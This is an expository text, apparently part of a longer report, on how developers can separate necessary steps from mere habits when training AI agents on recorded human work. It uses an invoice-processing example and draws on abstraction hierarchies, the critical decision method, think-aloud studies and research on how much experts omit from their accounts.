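Whether the analysis finds a purpose for the text file depends on which software the analyst includes, because object-related processes cover an object's limitations as well as its capabilities. The hierarchy links the copy to the completeness of the records only if it includes the old software, which lost entries. An analyst who worked from an outdated manual, or relied on a specialist who still distrusted the software, might leave the old system in and wrongly conclude that the copying is still necessary. Analysts should therefore date their entries and check that the equipment is still in use. If one subsidiary still runs the old software, the copying is still necessary there.

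Billman (2014), in *Work Representations for Evaluating and Modeling Human-Machine Systems*, uses the term "overhead" for demands that come from a device and not from the work. To find it, Billman draws up two tables, one showing which pieces of information each function of the work needs or changes, and the other showing which ones each part of the device displays or controls. Anything that appears only in the device's table is overhead. Switching on a machine is a simple example. Overhead is necessary while people use the device but becomes pointless once they stop, as happened with the text file. Much of what Meta hoped its models would learn from employees, such as how to use drop-down menus, is overhead. An agent with a direct connection to the accounting system would not need it.

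An action with no path to any purpose is only a candidate habit, because the hierarchy may be incomplete. Suppose the analysts had relied on a department handbook that mentioned prompt and accurate payment but not fraud. The phone call would then have had no path to a purpose, and a developer who deleted every such step would have removed the most valuable one. The developer could avoid this by first asking the specialist about the call, which would take a few minutes.

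### Different ways of serving one purpose

A path shows that an action can serve a purpose, but other ways to serve it may exist. Strategies analysis, a later phase of Vicente's framework, covers these alternatives. Once analysts know what the work requires and what activities follow from that, they list the ways people could carry out each activity. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), which applies the framework to children's use of voice assistants, stresses that the options vary with the conditions. Rasmussen and colleagues also intended their lists to include every strategy that field studies suggested workers could use, not just what one worker happened to do.

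The specialist can confirm a supplier's new bank details by calling the number on file, if someone answers, or by asking through the company's secure website, if the supplier has an account there. A letter to the supplier's registered address would also work if the payment is not due for several weeks. Replying to the email that requested the change would not protect the company, because a forger would confirm it. In a trace, however, that reply would look much like the other three methods, since each would appear as a message or call followed by an approval.

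For actions that are optional but legitimate, the requirement applies to the set of alternatives. A specialist might pass an invoice on with a yellow row, a note or an email, and could skip any one of these but not all three. A developer who tested each separately and removed it as replaceable would end up with an agent that never notified the colleague. The developer should record that the agent has to use one of the three and that the colleague has to know which. When several specialists use different methods, the list also helps the developer recognize acceptable alternatives.

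An agent may have reasons to choose differently from the person it learns from. Someone who jots down a subtotal to avoid having to remember it is coping with a limit of human memory that software may not share. An agent that cannot make phone calls needs another way to confirm bank details. It can use the secure website or hand the case to a person if the developer has recorded the function and its alternatives, rather than only "phone the supplier".

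### How far analysts agree

If two competent analysts produced different hierarchies for the same office, the same step could count as necessary in one and as a habit in the other. Researchers have seldom examined how often this happens. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models*, said that nobody had yet published an explicit comparison of models of similar systems. They compared two models, built independently at about the same time, of command and control on naval combat vessels.

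The models had similar content and similar kinds of entries, particularly for purposes and constraints. Some differences came from scope and level of detail, while others reflected more basic choices about how to model a ship, such as whether to include its sensors. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, an earlier version of the comparison, reports another such choice, which was whether to describe the ship and the vessels it encounters in a single model or in several connected parts. The models also differed in how they represented some of the more abstract constraints.

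This evidence is modest, since there were only two models, the ships were similar but not identical, and the people comparing the models had built them. Still, the pattern matters for sorting habits from necessary steps. The agreement on purposes is reassuring for the phone call, which links to an obvious purpose. But the judgment about the text file depends on whether the old software belongs in the model, and the judgment about the yellow row depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The naval analysts differed on what to include, among other things.

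In *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues (2014) tested a newer technique for listing the strategies available in a system, using novice analysts. They measured validity by comparing the analysts' results with a standard, and reliability by having the analysts repeat the analysis later. Individual analysts' performance was average, but combining their results into a group model improved both validity and reliability. Cornelissen and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts work alone first, and that a further analyst or the whole group then merge the results.

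Merging several analysts' lists recovers valid strategies that a single analyst would miss, but it also lets in more invalid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three analysts independently overlooks 30% of the valid strategies. Together they overlook only 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if each analyst also has a 10% chance of accepting a particular invalid strategy, such as replying to the suspicious email, the chance that at least one of them accepts it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Somebody therefore has to examine each entry before it goes into the final list. Merging also helps less when the analysts have all read the same handbook, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

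The test covered lists of strategies, not abstraction hierarchies, so the results may not carry over. Oh and Ham expect that consistent use of their questions will reduce differences between the hierarchies that analysts build. That is plausible, but they developed the questions through a discussion among three experts and a case study of reactor cooling systems, not by comparing the work of separate analysts.

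### Finding a purpose for anything

A determined analyst can connect almost any action to some purpose. The text file preserves information, which helps with record keeping, and good records help the company pay what it owes. The order of the documents might keep the supplier's figure from swaying the specialist. A coffee break keeps the specialist alert enough to spot errors. If any such chain is enough to justify a step, every step is justified and the hierarchy is useless for finding habits.

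The flexibility that makes the method useful for design adds to this difficulty. Naikar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recorded what workers said as they solved problems and plotted their reasoning on an abstraction hierarchy. Workers took different routes even on the same task, and all of the routes could be plotted on the hierarchy. That result is useful to a designer who wants to support many ways of working. But the studies do not show that the hierarchy can leave anything out, which a developer looking for unnecessary steps also needs to know.

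A stricter rule would have the analyst name, for each step, the measure that would get worse without it, under present conditions and with the rest of the process unchanged. Losses to fraud would rise without the phone call, but the records would be just as complete without the text file, so the chain from the file to the purpose does not count. Someone might object that the new software could also fail one day, which the company can investigate by checking the error logs and finding out whether it already has backups. The hierarchy narrows a vague argument about good bookkeeping to a question about one piece of software, though it does not settle the dispute.

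It is also safer to complete the hierarchy before looking at the recordings, and to have somebody else trace the steps. An analyst who has already watched the specialist maintain the text file may add "keeping spare copies" to the functions just to explain it. Any later addition should need support from a source other than the recording that prompted it.

This stricter rule can also go wrong. The specialist's reading order might reduce errors so slightly that nobody could tell by reasoning about it. The company then needs to compare results with and without that step.

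### Physical laws, policies and customs

The hierarchy is most reliable where physical laws govern the work. An engineer who maps a reactor's cooling system can check the description against the conservation of mass and energy, whatever the operators believe. Rasmussen's group called such constraints causal and distinguished them from intentional constraints, which come from laws, policies, values and customs. Most workplaces have both. Naikar and colleagues note that even a home can be analysed in terms of either kind of constraint, depending on whether the analyst is interested in the building or in the well-being of the people who live there.

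Invoice work is mainly intentional. It has something like a conservation law, since every payment has to match a reduction in what the company owes. But the company uses the day's exchange rate because someone decided that it should. If the finance director allowed the previous day's rate for small invoices, the wait would immediately lose its purpose for those invoices, with no change in the equipment. Intentional work can still be predictable. Rasmussen and colleagues observed that shared values and intentions can make behavior regular even when nothing physical requires it. But analysts usually have to learn what those values are by asking people or reading what people have written.

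Analysts who build the hierarchy from interviews may be relying on the same experts whose habits they are trying to identify. A specialist who believes that the text file is essential can say so in the recording session and again in the interview. The two statements are not independent, so their agreement proves little. Rasmussen and colleagues warned that in stable workplaces the original reasons for a routine tend to fade, and that workers may replace them with myths about why things are done, which the researchers called "operator logic". They advised analysts to study how the workplace functions instead of relying on these explanations. In a process plant, that can mean examining the pipes and valves. An accounts-payable office offers less to examine, although payment records, audit reports and the behavior of the software can help somewhat.

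Another difficulty is that customs can themselves enter the hierarchy, because intentional constraints include informal rules of conduct and established work practices. If everyone in the department keeps a text file, an analyst may reasonably list "keep a text file" among the local rules. The habit is then linked to a purpose merely because it is widespread. The analyst can avoid this by finding out who relies on a custom, and what would happen to them if it stopped, before entering it as a constraint. The colleague who watches for yellow rows is easy to identify, but there may be no one who relies on the text file.

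An analyst can also label each link in the hierarchy with its source: a physical fact, a written rule, an observed result or someone's word. In the invoice example, the software's record of when the exchange rates arrive is better evidence than a specialist's recollection. If the only source is someone's word, the analyst can ask that person to describe a specific time the step made a difference, as interviewers do in the critical decision method.

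## Interviewing an expert about a difficult case: the critical decision method

In the critical decision method, the interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times, asking what the expert noticed, wanted and considered at each point where events could have gone differently. This produces details that an analyst can compare with other evidence, such as a supplier, a sum of money and the order of events. A general explanation of a step, such as "we have to keep a record", is hard to check in this way.

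### From critical incidents to fire commanders

The American psychologist John Flanagan studied aircrews during the Second World War and described the critical incident technique in a 1954 article. Researchers who used the technique collected reports of particular occasions on which someone had done the job especially well or badly, instead of asking people what makes a good pilot. They then sorted the behaviors that had made the difference. This produced useful lists of what people did, but less information about what they had been thinking.

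In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues adapted Flanagan's technique to study fire commanders for the U.S. Army Research Institute. They wanted to know how commanders make decisions with incomplete information and less than a minute to decide. Klein's *Critical Decision Method* names Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco as co-developers.

They found that commanders seldom compared options. At about 80% of the decision points in one early study, the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. At fewer than 12%, the commander weighed options against each other. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, give the example of a fire in a laundry chute. Once the commander realizes the fire has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, the obvious response is to call a second alarm.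 In a harder case, a commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander imagined using the standard harness, saw it would not work, rejected another piece of equipment in the same way, and settled on a ladder belt without comparing any two of them.

These findings affected the researchers' questions. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) recall in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* that commanders often insisted they "had not made a decision", even when they agreed that someone else might have acted differently. Asking such a person to justify a choice invites an answer made up on the spot. Klein's interviewers therefore focused mainly on how commanders saw the situation and what they were trying to achieve.

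Such quick responses are not necessarily habits. The commander would not call a second alarm for a fire that had stayed in the chute. The interviewer needs to find out what the action depends on, and the expert may be able to explain this even without having deliberated.

### The interview, pass by pass

Klein and MacGregor look for incidents in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. They usually choose something from the previous three months, although they found that people still remembered critical incidents clearly after a year or more. Mistakes also make good material. In the invoice office, a suitable incident would be a change of bank details that turned out to be an attempted fraud. Klein and MacGregor also warn that, when choosing an expert, rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill.

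The expert then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. *Eliciting Information Portrayal Requirements* (Wong, Sallis and O'Hare, 1997) describes interviews with five ambulance dispatchers in Sydney, with five to nine years of experience each. Asking the dispatchers what had happened worked less well than asking what the interviewer would have seen them do and heard them say when the emergency slip arrived. The second question suits the study of recorded work because it draws out actions as well as opinions. Next, the interviewer tells the story back to the expert, who corrects it and usually adds to it.

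On the next pass, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline of events, actions and what the expert knew at each moment. Wong and colleagues wrote each event on a sticky note and at first left the notes unordered, because questions about sequence distracted the dispatchers from remembering what they had done. When the dispatchers later arranged the notes, they recalled more details. An interviewer who has a trace of the incident can check the timeline against it, and the expert can fill in what the trace lacks, such as what the supplier said on the phone.

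The interviewer and the expert then mark the decision points, the moments when the expert could have taken a different course. A moment counts even if the expert doesn't remember making a choice. In the study by Taynor and colleagues, the firefighters picked 68 of the 110 decision points, and interviewers who had watched them at work picked the other 42. The firefighters had recognized the situation instantly and responded automatically at 26% of the points they picked themselves and 36% of those the interviewers picked. That difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if experts overlook their most automatic actions. A developer looking for habits should have someone else watch the recording and mark some of the points.

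The interviewer goes through the decision points one at a time, using prepared questions called probes. On the last pass, the interviewer asks what a beginner would have done and which facts would have led the expert to act differently. Militello (2026) writes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that the whole interview can take up to two hours.

### What each probe can show

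Researchers choose probes to suit the study, and few studies use all of them. The table adapts six common ones to the invoice example.

| Probe | Question to the specialist | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see just before you did this? | The condition that the step depends on |
| Goals | What were you trying to make sure of? | A possible purpose, in the specialist's own words |
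| Options considered | What else could you have done? | Other ways to serve the same purpose |
| Precedents | Did this remind you of an earlier case? | Where the step came from, and whether that cause still exists |
| Likely novice errors | What would a new colleague have got wrong? | Steps that do harm when someone leaves them out |
| Hypothetical changes | What would have happened if you had skipped this? | Whether the specialist can name a loss |

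Questions about cues help because they connect an action to its circumstances. One supervisor Taynor and colleagues interviewed had crews digging a fire line between steep ridges, in smoke so thick that they had hardly seen the fire for days. He asked for a helicopter to look for fire below them and briefed the crews on an escape route to a creek. His observers had reported no immediate fire activity, so someone reading only a log of his orders might think he was cautious by temperament. In the interview he explained that the smoke was lifting, which makes a fire more active, and that technicians were about to take the radio repeater off the air, so he might get less warning than usual. When observers then reported smoke below, he sent the crews straight down the hill, and the fire arrived soon afterwards.

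The probe for options uncovers things that a recording can't contain. A dispatcher in Sydney sent an ambulance and a supervisor to a canyoner with a fractured ankle. A record of vehicle movements would show those two dispatches, but the decision chart that Wong and colleagues drew from the interview also shows that the dispatcher had considered a rescue helicopter, which the weather had grounded. An agent trained only on the vehicle movements might learn to send a supervisor by road in good weather too.

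A precedent can be evidence of either intent or habit. Klein and MacGregor report that a fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned through. That reason for the order still applies, because burning supports still fail. In the invoice example, a precedent for the text file would involve software that the company no longer uses. The interviewer should therefore ask when the earlier case happened and what has changed since.

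The question about beginners needs a follow-up about what would go wrong as a result of the mistake, because experts may consider it a mistake to leave out a pointless ritual. Questions about goals are the least reliable on their own, because people can attach a respectable goal to almost anything they do. The hypothetical question is harder to answer with a generality. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor singled it out as one of the more useful questions. Asking what might have happened without an action brought out the expectations and reasons behind it.

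### An invented interview

Suppose the specialist describes a Thursday in March when an email arrived, apparently from a long-standing supplier, with new bank details for a $40,000 invoice. The timeline shows that the specialist copied the total into the text file, noticed the new account number, and phoned the supplier, who knew nothing about the email. The interviewer has also watched the recording.

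"What were you trying to make sure of when you rang?" the interviewer asks. The specialist says it is company policy to ring. That is true but does not explain what the call is for, so the interviewer changes one fact. "Suppose there had been a phone number at the bottom of the email, and you had rung that one."

"Then I'd have been talking to whoever wrote the email," says the specialist. "I use the number we already had. If nobody picks up, I hold the invoice."

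The interviewer asks the same opening question about the text file. "Not losing the figure," says the specialist. "You need a record." This reason sounds at least as good as the one for the phone call. The interviewer asks when the copy was last useful, and the specialist remembers a month-end when the old software lost a whole batch of entries and the file saved two days' work. The interviewer then asks whether it has been useful since the new software came in.

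"Never, now that you ask," says the specialist. The interviewer asks what would have happened that Thursday without the copy. "Nothing," the specialist says. "It would just have felt wrong."

The hypothetical change revealed why the specialist makes the call and which number to use. An agent that learned only to phone the supplier when bank details change might call the number in the email and treat the change as confirmed. The precedent showed that the text file was a leftover, because the specialist remembered that it last helped before the change of software.

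### From the transcript to the goals

An hour-long interview produces a long transcript, and the literature on the method gives limited guidance on how to analyze it. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, observed that the two key publications did not explain the analysis well.

Wong and colleagues' procedure for the dispatchers' interviews used a table for each decision point. They recorded the cues, the dispatcher's assessment of the situation, the action taken, the reason for choosing that action (the rationale) and the higher goal it served (the purpose). In the invoice example, the rationale for using the number on file is that a forger could have supplied any other number, and the purpose is to pay the right company.

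The researchers then compared the purposes from all the incidents, grouped similar ones and named each group. This produced five goals for ambulance dispatch, including prompt notification of emergencies and keeping track of the overall situation. The same comparison could help reveal habits that no longer serve their original purpose. If several invoice specialists described incidents from the past ten years, "not losing entries" would appear as a purpose only in the older incidents.

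However, the analyst has to interpret much of what the expert says. Wong and colleagues note that speakers seldom state a purpose in a single sentence, so the analyst infers it from a longer passage. An analyst who has just built an abstraction hierarchy may be tempted to fit every answer into it. Wong later proposed an alternative called Emergent Themes Analysis, partly to keep analysts from missing insights because of their prior expectations.

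### A shorter toolkit for practitioners

Doing these interviews well takes practice. Beginners struggle to find a suitable incident, keep the timeline in order and ask the right probe at the right moment. The U.S. Navy wanted a method its own instructors could use, and Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published applied cognitive task analysis in 1998 after a two-and-a-half-year project. It has three techniques, which practitioners can use together or separately.

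To make a task diagram, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and gives the interviewer a rough overview of the job. The diagram is a poor way to look for habits, because the expert is unlikely to list copying a total as a main step or to call it difficult.

The knowledge audit replaces the single long story with several short examples. The interviewer asks about aspects of expertise, such as noticing that something is abnormal, improvising, or knowing tricks of the trade, and follows each example with questions about cues and strategies. One prompt is about working around the limitations of equipment. The text file began as such a workaround, so the expert might mention it even if the interviewer had never seen the recording. The interviewer would still have to ask whether the equipment has the same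 limitation today, which is easy to forget when collecting good tricks for a training course.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario, on paper or in a simulator, and then answers probes about its main events. The interviewer doesn't have to find an incident or reconstruct a timeline. The interviewer can also control the facts, which is more useful for separating intent from habit. A developer could write two scenarios, one where the exchange rates arrive at 3 pm and one where they arrive at 1 pm, and see whether the specialist starts earlier in the second. Several specialists can also work through the same scenario, whereas each real incident happened to only one of them.

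Militello tested the toolkit on psychology graduate students with no experience of cognitive task analysis. Twelve students interviewed civilian firefighters and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. Subject-matter experts and cognitive psychologists then rated the students' material without knowing which interview group each student had been in. Militello reports that after a six-hour workshop the students could obtain accurate, relevant information about the thinking behind the work and turn it into training materials. This is encouraging for a company without human-factors staff. But the raters judged whether the information was relevant and concerned with thinking, and a well-described habit could meet both criteria.

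### What the reliability and validity studies found

Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt reviewed the evidence on the critical decision method in 1998. According to Militello's summary, they cited studies in which people reported incidents the same way three and five months after a first interview, and others in which independent coders agreed about what the transcripts contained.

The summary cites the wildland firefighting study for the first of these findings, but the 1990 report of that study describes a different comparison. Taynor and colleagues interviewed 17 commanders with a median of 24 years' firefighting experience. They collected 50 decision points at the fire, 28 in interviews three months later and 32 by telephone after five months. They tested whether early and late interviews produced similar kinds of decisions overall. They could not compare repeated accounts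 of the same decision, because all 110 decision points were different.

They more or less did. Instant recognition followed by an automatic response made up 38% of the decision points from the fire and 23% of the later ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the samples were so small that the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of about 30 percentage points. If there was a real gap, the commanders may have reported more deliberation as time passed, or they may have forgotten the decisions that took no thought. Either would matter to someone looking for habits, and is a reason to hold the interview within days of the recording.

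Two coders independently classified 18 of the decision points. They agreed on 17 (94%) about how the commander had selected an action, and on 16 (89%) about whether the commander had recognized the situation or had to work it out. Some agreement would occur by chance, because most of the points fell into the same broad group. If two coders each labeled 80% of the points "recognized" at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). The coders were also sorting decisions by how people had made them, and nobody has shown that two analysts reading the same interview would agree equally well about which steps the work requires.

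Research with neonatal nurses provides the main evidence on validity. Premature babies can develop necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) explains that its early signs are small changes, each likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay in intensive care. Experienced nurses follow these signs over time and notice when several occur together. The teaching literature did little to help new nurses develop this skill. In a recording, a nurse's repeated visits to one baby over a trivial sign might look like a personal quirk, but a developer who removed them would be dropping a necessary step.

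In related studies that Militello describes, a separate group of nurses judged the findings from critical decision interviews to be accurate, specific and useful. The interviews also revealed expertise that existing training materials had missed. Review by independent practitioners is a good way to catch one person's idiosyncrasies, because the others would not recognize them, but it is less effective at catching conventions, because the reviewers may share them.

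The method is fairly time-consuming. The interview takes an hour or two, but getting to know a new field beforehand can take weeks, and somebody has to transcribe and analyze the recordings. People have put the results to practical use. Interviews with paramedics produced an inventory of early signs of a heart attack, which became the basis of a training video. In another project, short case studies of data analysts at work gave a sponsor a better understanding of their expertise, and the sponsor abandoned a plan to replace it with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Klein and MacGregor add that the people they interviewed were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the written accounts. This is weaker evidence of the method's usefulness, since experts may be pleased with an account that repeats their own mistakes.

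### Routine work and the habits in it

The critical decision method is poorly suited to finding habits because it deliberately avoids routine cases. Klein and MacGregor reasoned that interviewers learn little by asking about such cases, because the expert's knowledge of them "has become automatic and unconscious". They also avoided entirely new situations, which reveal how people reason in general but not what they know about their own field. They chose difficult cases in between, in which experience had made the difference.

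That makes sense for training fire commanders. But in the invoice office, bank details change on only ten invoices out of 10,000, while the specialist copies the total into the text file every time. Someone describing an attempted fraud has no reason to mention the file, and the interviewer in the invented example asked about it only because the recording showed it. Klein and MacGregor also warn that experts recall vivid events more easily than ordinary ones, and this can affect the cases they choose to describe. A developer who relied only on these interviews would learn very little about the other 9,990 invoices.

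Unusual incidents can still help explain a routine step if they disrupt it. After watching forty identical days, nobody can tell whether the specialist is waiting for 3 pm or for the exchange rates. If the feed once failed and the specialist remembers holding the foreign invoices until the rates came through at five, that incident is evidence that the specialist was waiting for the rates. An interviewer looking for habits should therefore choose some incidents because they interfered with a particular step, even if they were not dramatic. Such incidents may be hard to find, since people are unlikely to remember a day when the rates arrived early and nothing went wrong.

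When nobody remembers a relevant incident, the interviewer can ask about a hypothetical change, such as what would follow if the rates came at noon or if the software could never lose an entry. This resembles Adams's experiment with the rats, except that the interviewer gets only a prediction. A specialist may sincerely say that they would stop copying the total and then copy it again the next morning. Asking what would happen to the payment is safer than asking what the specialist would do, because other people can check the answer.

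The interviewer can also pair each difficult case with a routine one, such as an ordinary invoice from the same week, and use the same probes for both. The phone call appears only in the fraud case, so it must depend on something present there, which the specialist can identify. The text file and the check of the invoice against the purchase order appear in both cases, so pairing the cases can't show which is a habit and which is a requirement that always applies. The interviewer has to ask what would happen if each were left out. Skipping the check might lead the company to pay for goods it never ordered, but the specialist can't name any loss from skipping the text file.

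Pairing would bring the interview closer to other ways of studying experts. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides the techniques into three families: analyzing the tasks that experts usually perform, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking about it. A recording of ordinary work provides material for the first family, and a scenario with altered facts belongs to the third.

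No published study appears to have tested whether paired routine cases help interviewers separate habits from necessary steps. Support for hypothetical questions comes from interviewers' experience, and researchers do not seem to have compared interviews with and without such questions for this purpose. A fair test would need a job whose necessary steps the researchers already knew, so that they could count the habits interviewers caught and the necessary steps they wrongly dismissed with each kind of interview. Until someone runs that test, a developer should treat the answer "nothing would have happened" as a reason to try the work without that step, under supervision, before removing it from what the agent learns.

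## How complete and accurate experts' accounts are

Interviews can draw out reasons that no recording contains, but experts may leave out steps that have become automatic, or give a plausible reason for a step when the real cause was something else. A specialist describing an attempted fraud might forget to mention looking up the supplier's old phone number. They might also say they keep the text file because "you need a record", when they actually keep it out of habit.

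Omissions and false reasons tend to cause different errors. A developer who keeps only the steps the specialist mentions will drop necessary steps the specialist forgot, while one who keeps every step given a good reason will keep the text file. A trace can show an omitted action, such as opening the supplier's record, but it can't confirm a stated reason.

### Whether people know their own reasons

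Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct knowledge of why they did something. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied it when asked whether it might have mattered.

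In another experiment, people memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered unrelated questions. Memorizing the pairs roughly doubled the chance that people would give a related answer, such as Tide when they were asked to name a detergent. They said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason usually infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. They noted that outsiders who had only read a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. These explanations can be right, since a plausible cause is often the real one. But if any colleague could have guessed the specialist's reason for keeping the text file, hearing it from the specialist adds little.

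Critics objected that the stocking experiment asked too much of the shoppers. Each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, but the effect of position appears only across many shoppers. An invoice specialist who has handled thousands of invoices has had more chances to notice what changes their own behavior, though one who has never worked without the text file can't compare working with it to working without it.

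K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. People can report what they are attending to at the time or very soon afterwards. When asked about something they never attended to, they infer an answer. Many participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies had answered "why" questions after the event, about influences they had probably never attended to.

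Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to say whatever passes through their minds while they work, without explaining it. Putting thoughts into words may slow people down, but it should not change what they do. Asking for explanations can change it, because people then think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud without explaining had no measurable effect on performance, while having to explain tended to improve it. A teacher might welcome that improvement, but it is a problem for a developer who wants a record of ordinary work, because the recording then shows unusually careful work.

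The two sides disagree about the reasons people give, but not much about automatic steps. Someone who performs a step without attending to it has nothing to report. Automatic steps can be necessary, so if an expert doesn't mention a step while thinking aloud, that doesn't show the step is just a habit.

### Speaking during the work, over a replay or from memory

A developer can ask experts for an account while they work, while they watch a recording of the work, or later, from memory alone.

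| When the expert speaks | What this captures well | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| During the work | Passing thoughts, doubts and rejected options | It slows the work, and requests for reasons can change it |
| Over a replay | What happened and in what order, without disturbing the work | The expert knows the outcome and may interpret the recording as an onlooker would |
| From memory | The main choices and the expert's overall judgment | Small steps disappear, and the usual procedure may replace what happened that day |

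Experts can't always describe their work while doing it. A specialist can't talk to a supplier and describe the call at the same time, and a surgeon may not want to voice doubts in front of a patient who is awake. The next best choice is a replay. In one study of trauma care, four team leaders wore eye-tracking glasses during ten resuscitations, then gave interviews while watching the video from their own point of view. The video shows the expert what was visible at each moment, which makes it harder to substitute a textbook version of events. But it can't bring back a forgotten thought, and experts who see their own hands do something puzzling may make up a reason for it.

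In *Think-Aloud Computing*, Krosnick, Anderson and colleagues (2021) compared talking during computer work with talking afterwards, using the kind of work that companies now record to train agents. Twelve people from the researchers' own organization wrote code, made slides or built 3D models. Each worked on two 15-minute tasks, talking throughout one and describing the other only afterwards. They produced a median of 61 utterances (stretches of speech without a pause of more than a second) when talking during the work and 16 when talking afterwards.

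People more often mentioned small steps, frustrations, plans and decisions when they spoke during the work, and limitations and what they had left unfinished when they spoke afterwards. Eight of the twelve were confident they had captured everything important when speaking afterwards, compared with six when speaking during the work. That difference is too small to mean much, but confidence did not rise with the amount people said.

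One of the modelers explained why the reasons matter. A colleague who finds a 10-degree angle in a model needs to know whether the designer chose it arbitrarily, in which case 12 degrees would also work, or because the part has to mesh with something else at exactly that angle. The colleague can't tell which from the finished model alone.

Krosnick and colleagues then built a tool that recorded speech along with the screen and the software commands, and compared it with written notes in a study of another twelve people. The speech contained alternatives and small adjustments that the notes lacked. For example, a modeler tried a thickness of 2 inches and reduced it to 1.5, because 2 inches would have required thick stock. The researchers called such decisions unconscious, which seems too strong, since the modeler explained the change while making it. People hardly notice these decisions and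 would not bother to write them down. Six people in each condition rated the effort as low, so talking was apparently no more burdensome than taking notes.

The tool went further than Ericsson and Simon would have advised. An on-screen gauge filled toward a marked target as people spoke about "design intent". It also flashed when someone pressed "undo" several times in a row, which is a clever way to find moments when a decision has probably just changed. But rewarding people for talking about intent may also encourage them to invent it. In the earlier study, a programmer working without a plan found it difficult to justify each action while performing it. Someone in that position may well produce a justification anyway, and the developer would then store it next to the trace as the reason for the click.

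Krosnick and colleagues did not test whether other people could use the recordings, or whether the stated reasons were true. The results support having experts talk while they work, as long as developers collecting the demonstrations don't treat the remarks as a complete list of the necessary steps. Developers can ask for reasons during the replay, when the questions no longer affect the work.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

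Advocates of cognitive task analysis often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they do when they describe it. Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011), in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, advertised a training workshop by saying that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when describing a complex task. The workshop description cited no study. Others have since repeated the figure as 70% of all the information a novice needs, which is a much broader claim.

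In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube, or shunt, into the main artery of the thigh in an emergency. Four described the operation from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

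That result comes from four people and one operation. The final protocol came from the cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved it. If the researchers used that protocol to score the surgeons, the one who had been interviewed would be expected to come closest to it. Clark and colleagues also reported that the interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods. This figure is easy to confuse with the omission rate. If someone mentions 30 of 100 steps, an account that is 70% more complete contains 51 steps, not 100.

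An earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), found similar rates for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel through a flexible tube. The researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, as they demonstrated the procedure to trainees. The surgeons thought aloud and had been told to be as thorough as possible. On average, they mentioned about half of the 26 steps on the researchers' list, explained how to carry out only about a third of the 26, and omitted 65% of the decisions.

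The evidence therefore supports the claim that a few surgeons omitted around two-thirds of the decisions on researchers' lists when describing particular operations, but it gives much less support to a general law about experts. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions. Only six had set out to investigate what people omit when they describe or teach a procedure, and the review did not assess the risk of bias in any of the 80.

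### The emergency-airway study

The study with the most detail on omissions, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching the operation in 2010 and transcribed what they said. They interviewed the same three experts, first using free recall and then cognitive task analysis prompts. They also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. The table compares the teaching sessions with that list.

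| Type of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%) without prompts and 31 (66%) after the interviewer began prompting them.

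The 73% omission rate for decisions is based on only three experts and five decisions, which is 11 omissions out of a possible 15. If one expert had mentioned one more decision, the rate would have been 67%.

The increase from 20 steps to 31 is better evidence of forgetting than the omission rates are, because it comes from comparing two accounts by the same person and does not depend on all surgeons operating the same way. An expert who leaves out a step at first but describes it when questioned presumably knew it all along. Leading questions could inflate the second count somewhat, since a surgeon may agree that a step belongs in the operation without usually performing it.

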